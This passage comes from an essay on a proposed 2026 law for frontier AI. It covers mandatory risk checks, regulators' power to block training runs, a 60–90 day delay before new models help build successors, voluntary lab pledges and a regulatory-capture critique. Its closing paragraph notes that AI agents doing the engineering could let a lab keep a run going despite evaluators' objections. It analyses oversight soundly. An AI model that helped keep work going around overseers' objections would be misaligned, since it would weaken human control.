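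On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting these checks into law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release. The embedded evaluators would work somewhat like bank supervisors.

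The proposal would also put some delay back into automated research. A much more capable model couldn't help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. If an automated lab needs 30 days to build each successor with its latest model's help, a 60-day wait would triple the length of each cycle. A lab that needs 300 days would take only 20% longer. The real slowdown would be smaller, because both labs could keep working with older models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which should give its researchers time to study a new model first, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

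Disclosure can help even when outsiders have no access to the labs. Five of Field and colleagues' participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits on what AI may do, because precise limits tend to miss the danger they target and vague ones are hard to enforce. Existing law has forced some disclosure, such as the compute figures in Anthropic's registration statement.

But most of what labs promised in 2026 is voluntary. The accord they signed at the White House on September 29 left them to "self-police", and by the end of November there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, so the company could end them. Zvi calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

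David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's plan for the opposite reason. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain, because large labs can afford fixed costs that start-ups can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection, but a start-up would still face those costs once it approached the frontier, when it might be about to compete with Anthropic.

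Outsiders also can't stop a training run by refusing to work on it, as a large enough group of engineers can. If AI agents do the engineering, a lab could continue the run despite an evaluator's objections. An evaluator without legal powers can only report a problem, though under the law Amodei proposes, a regulator could then stop the run.
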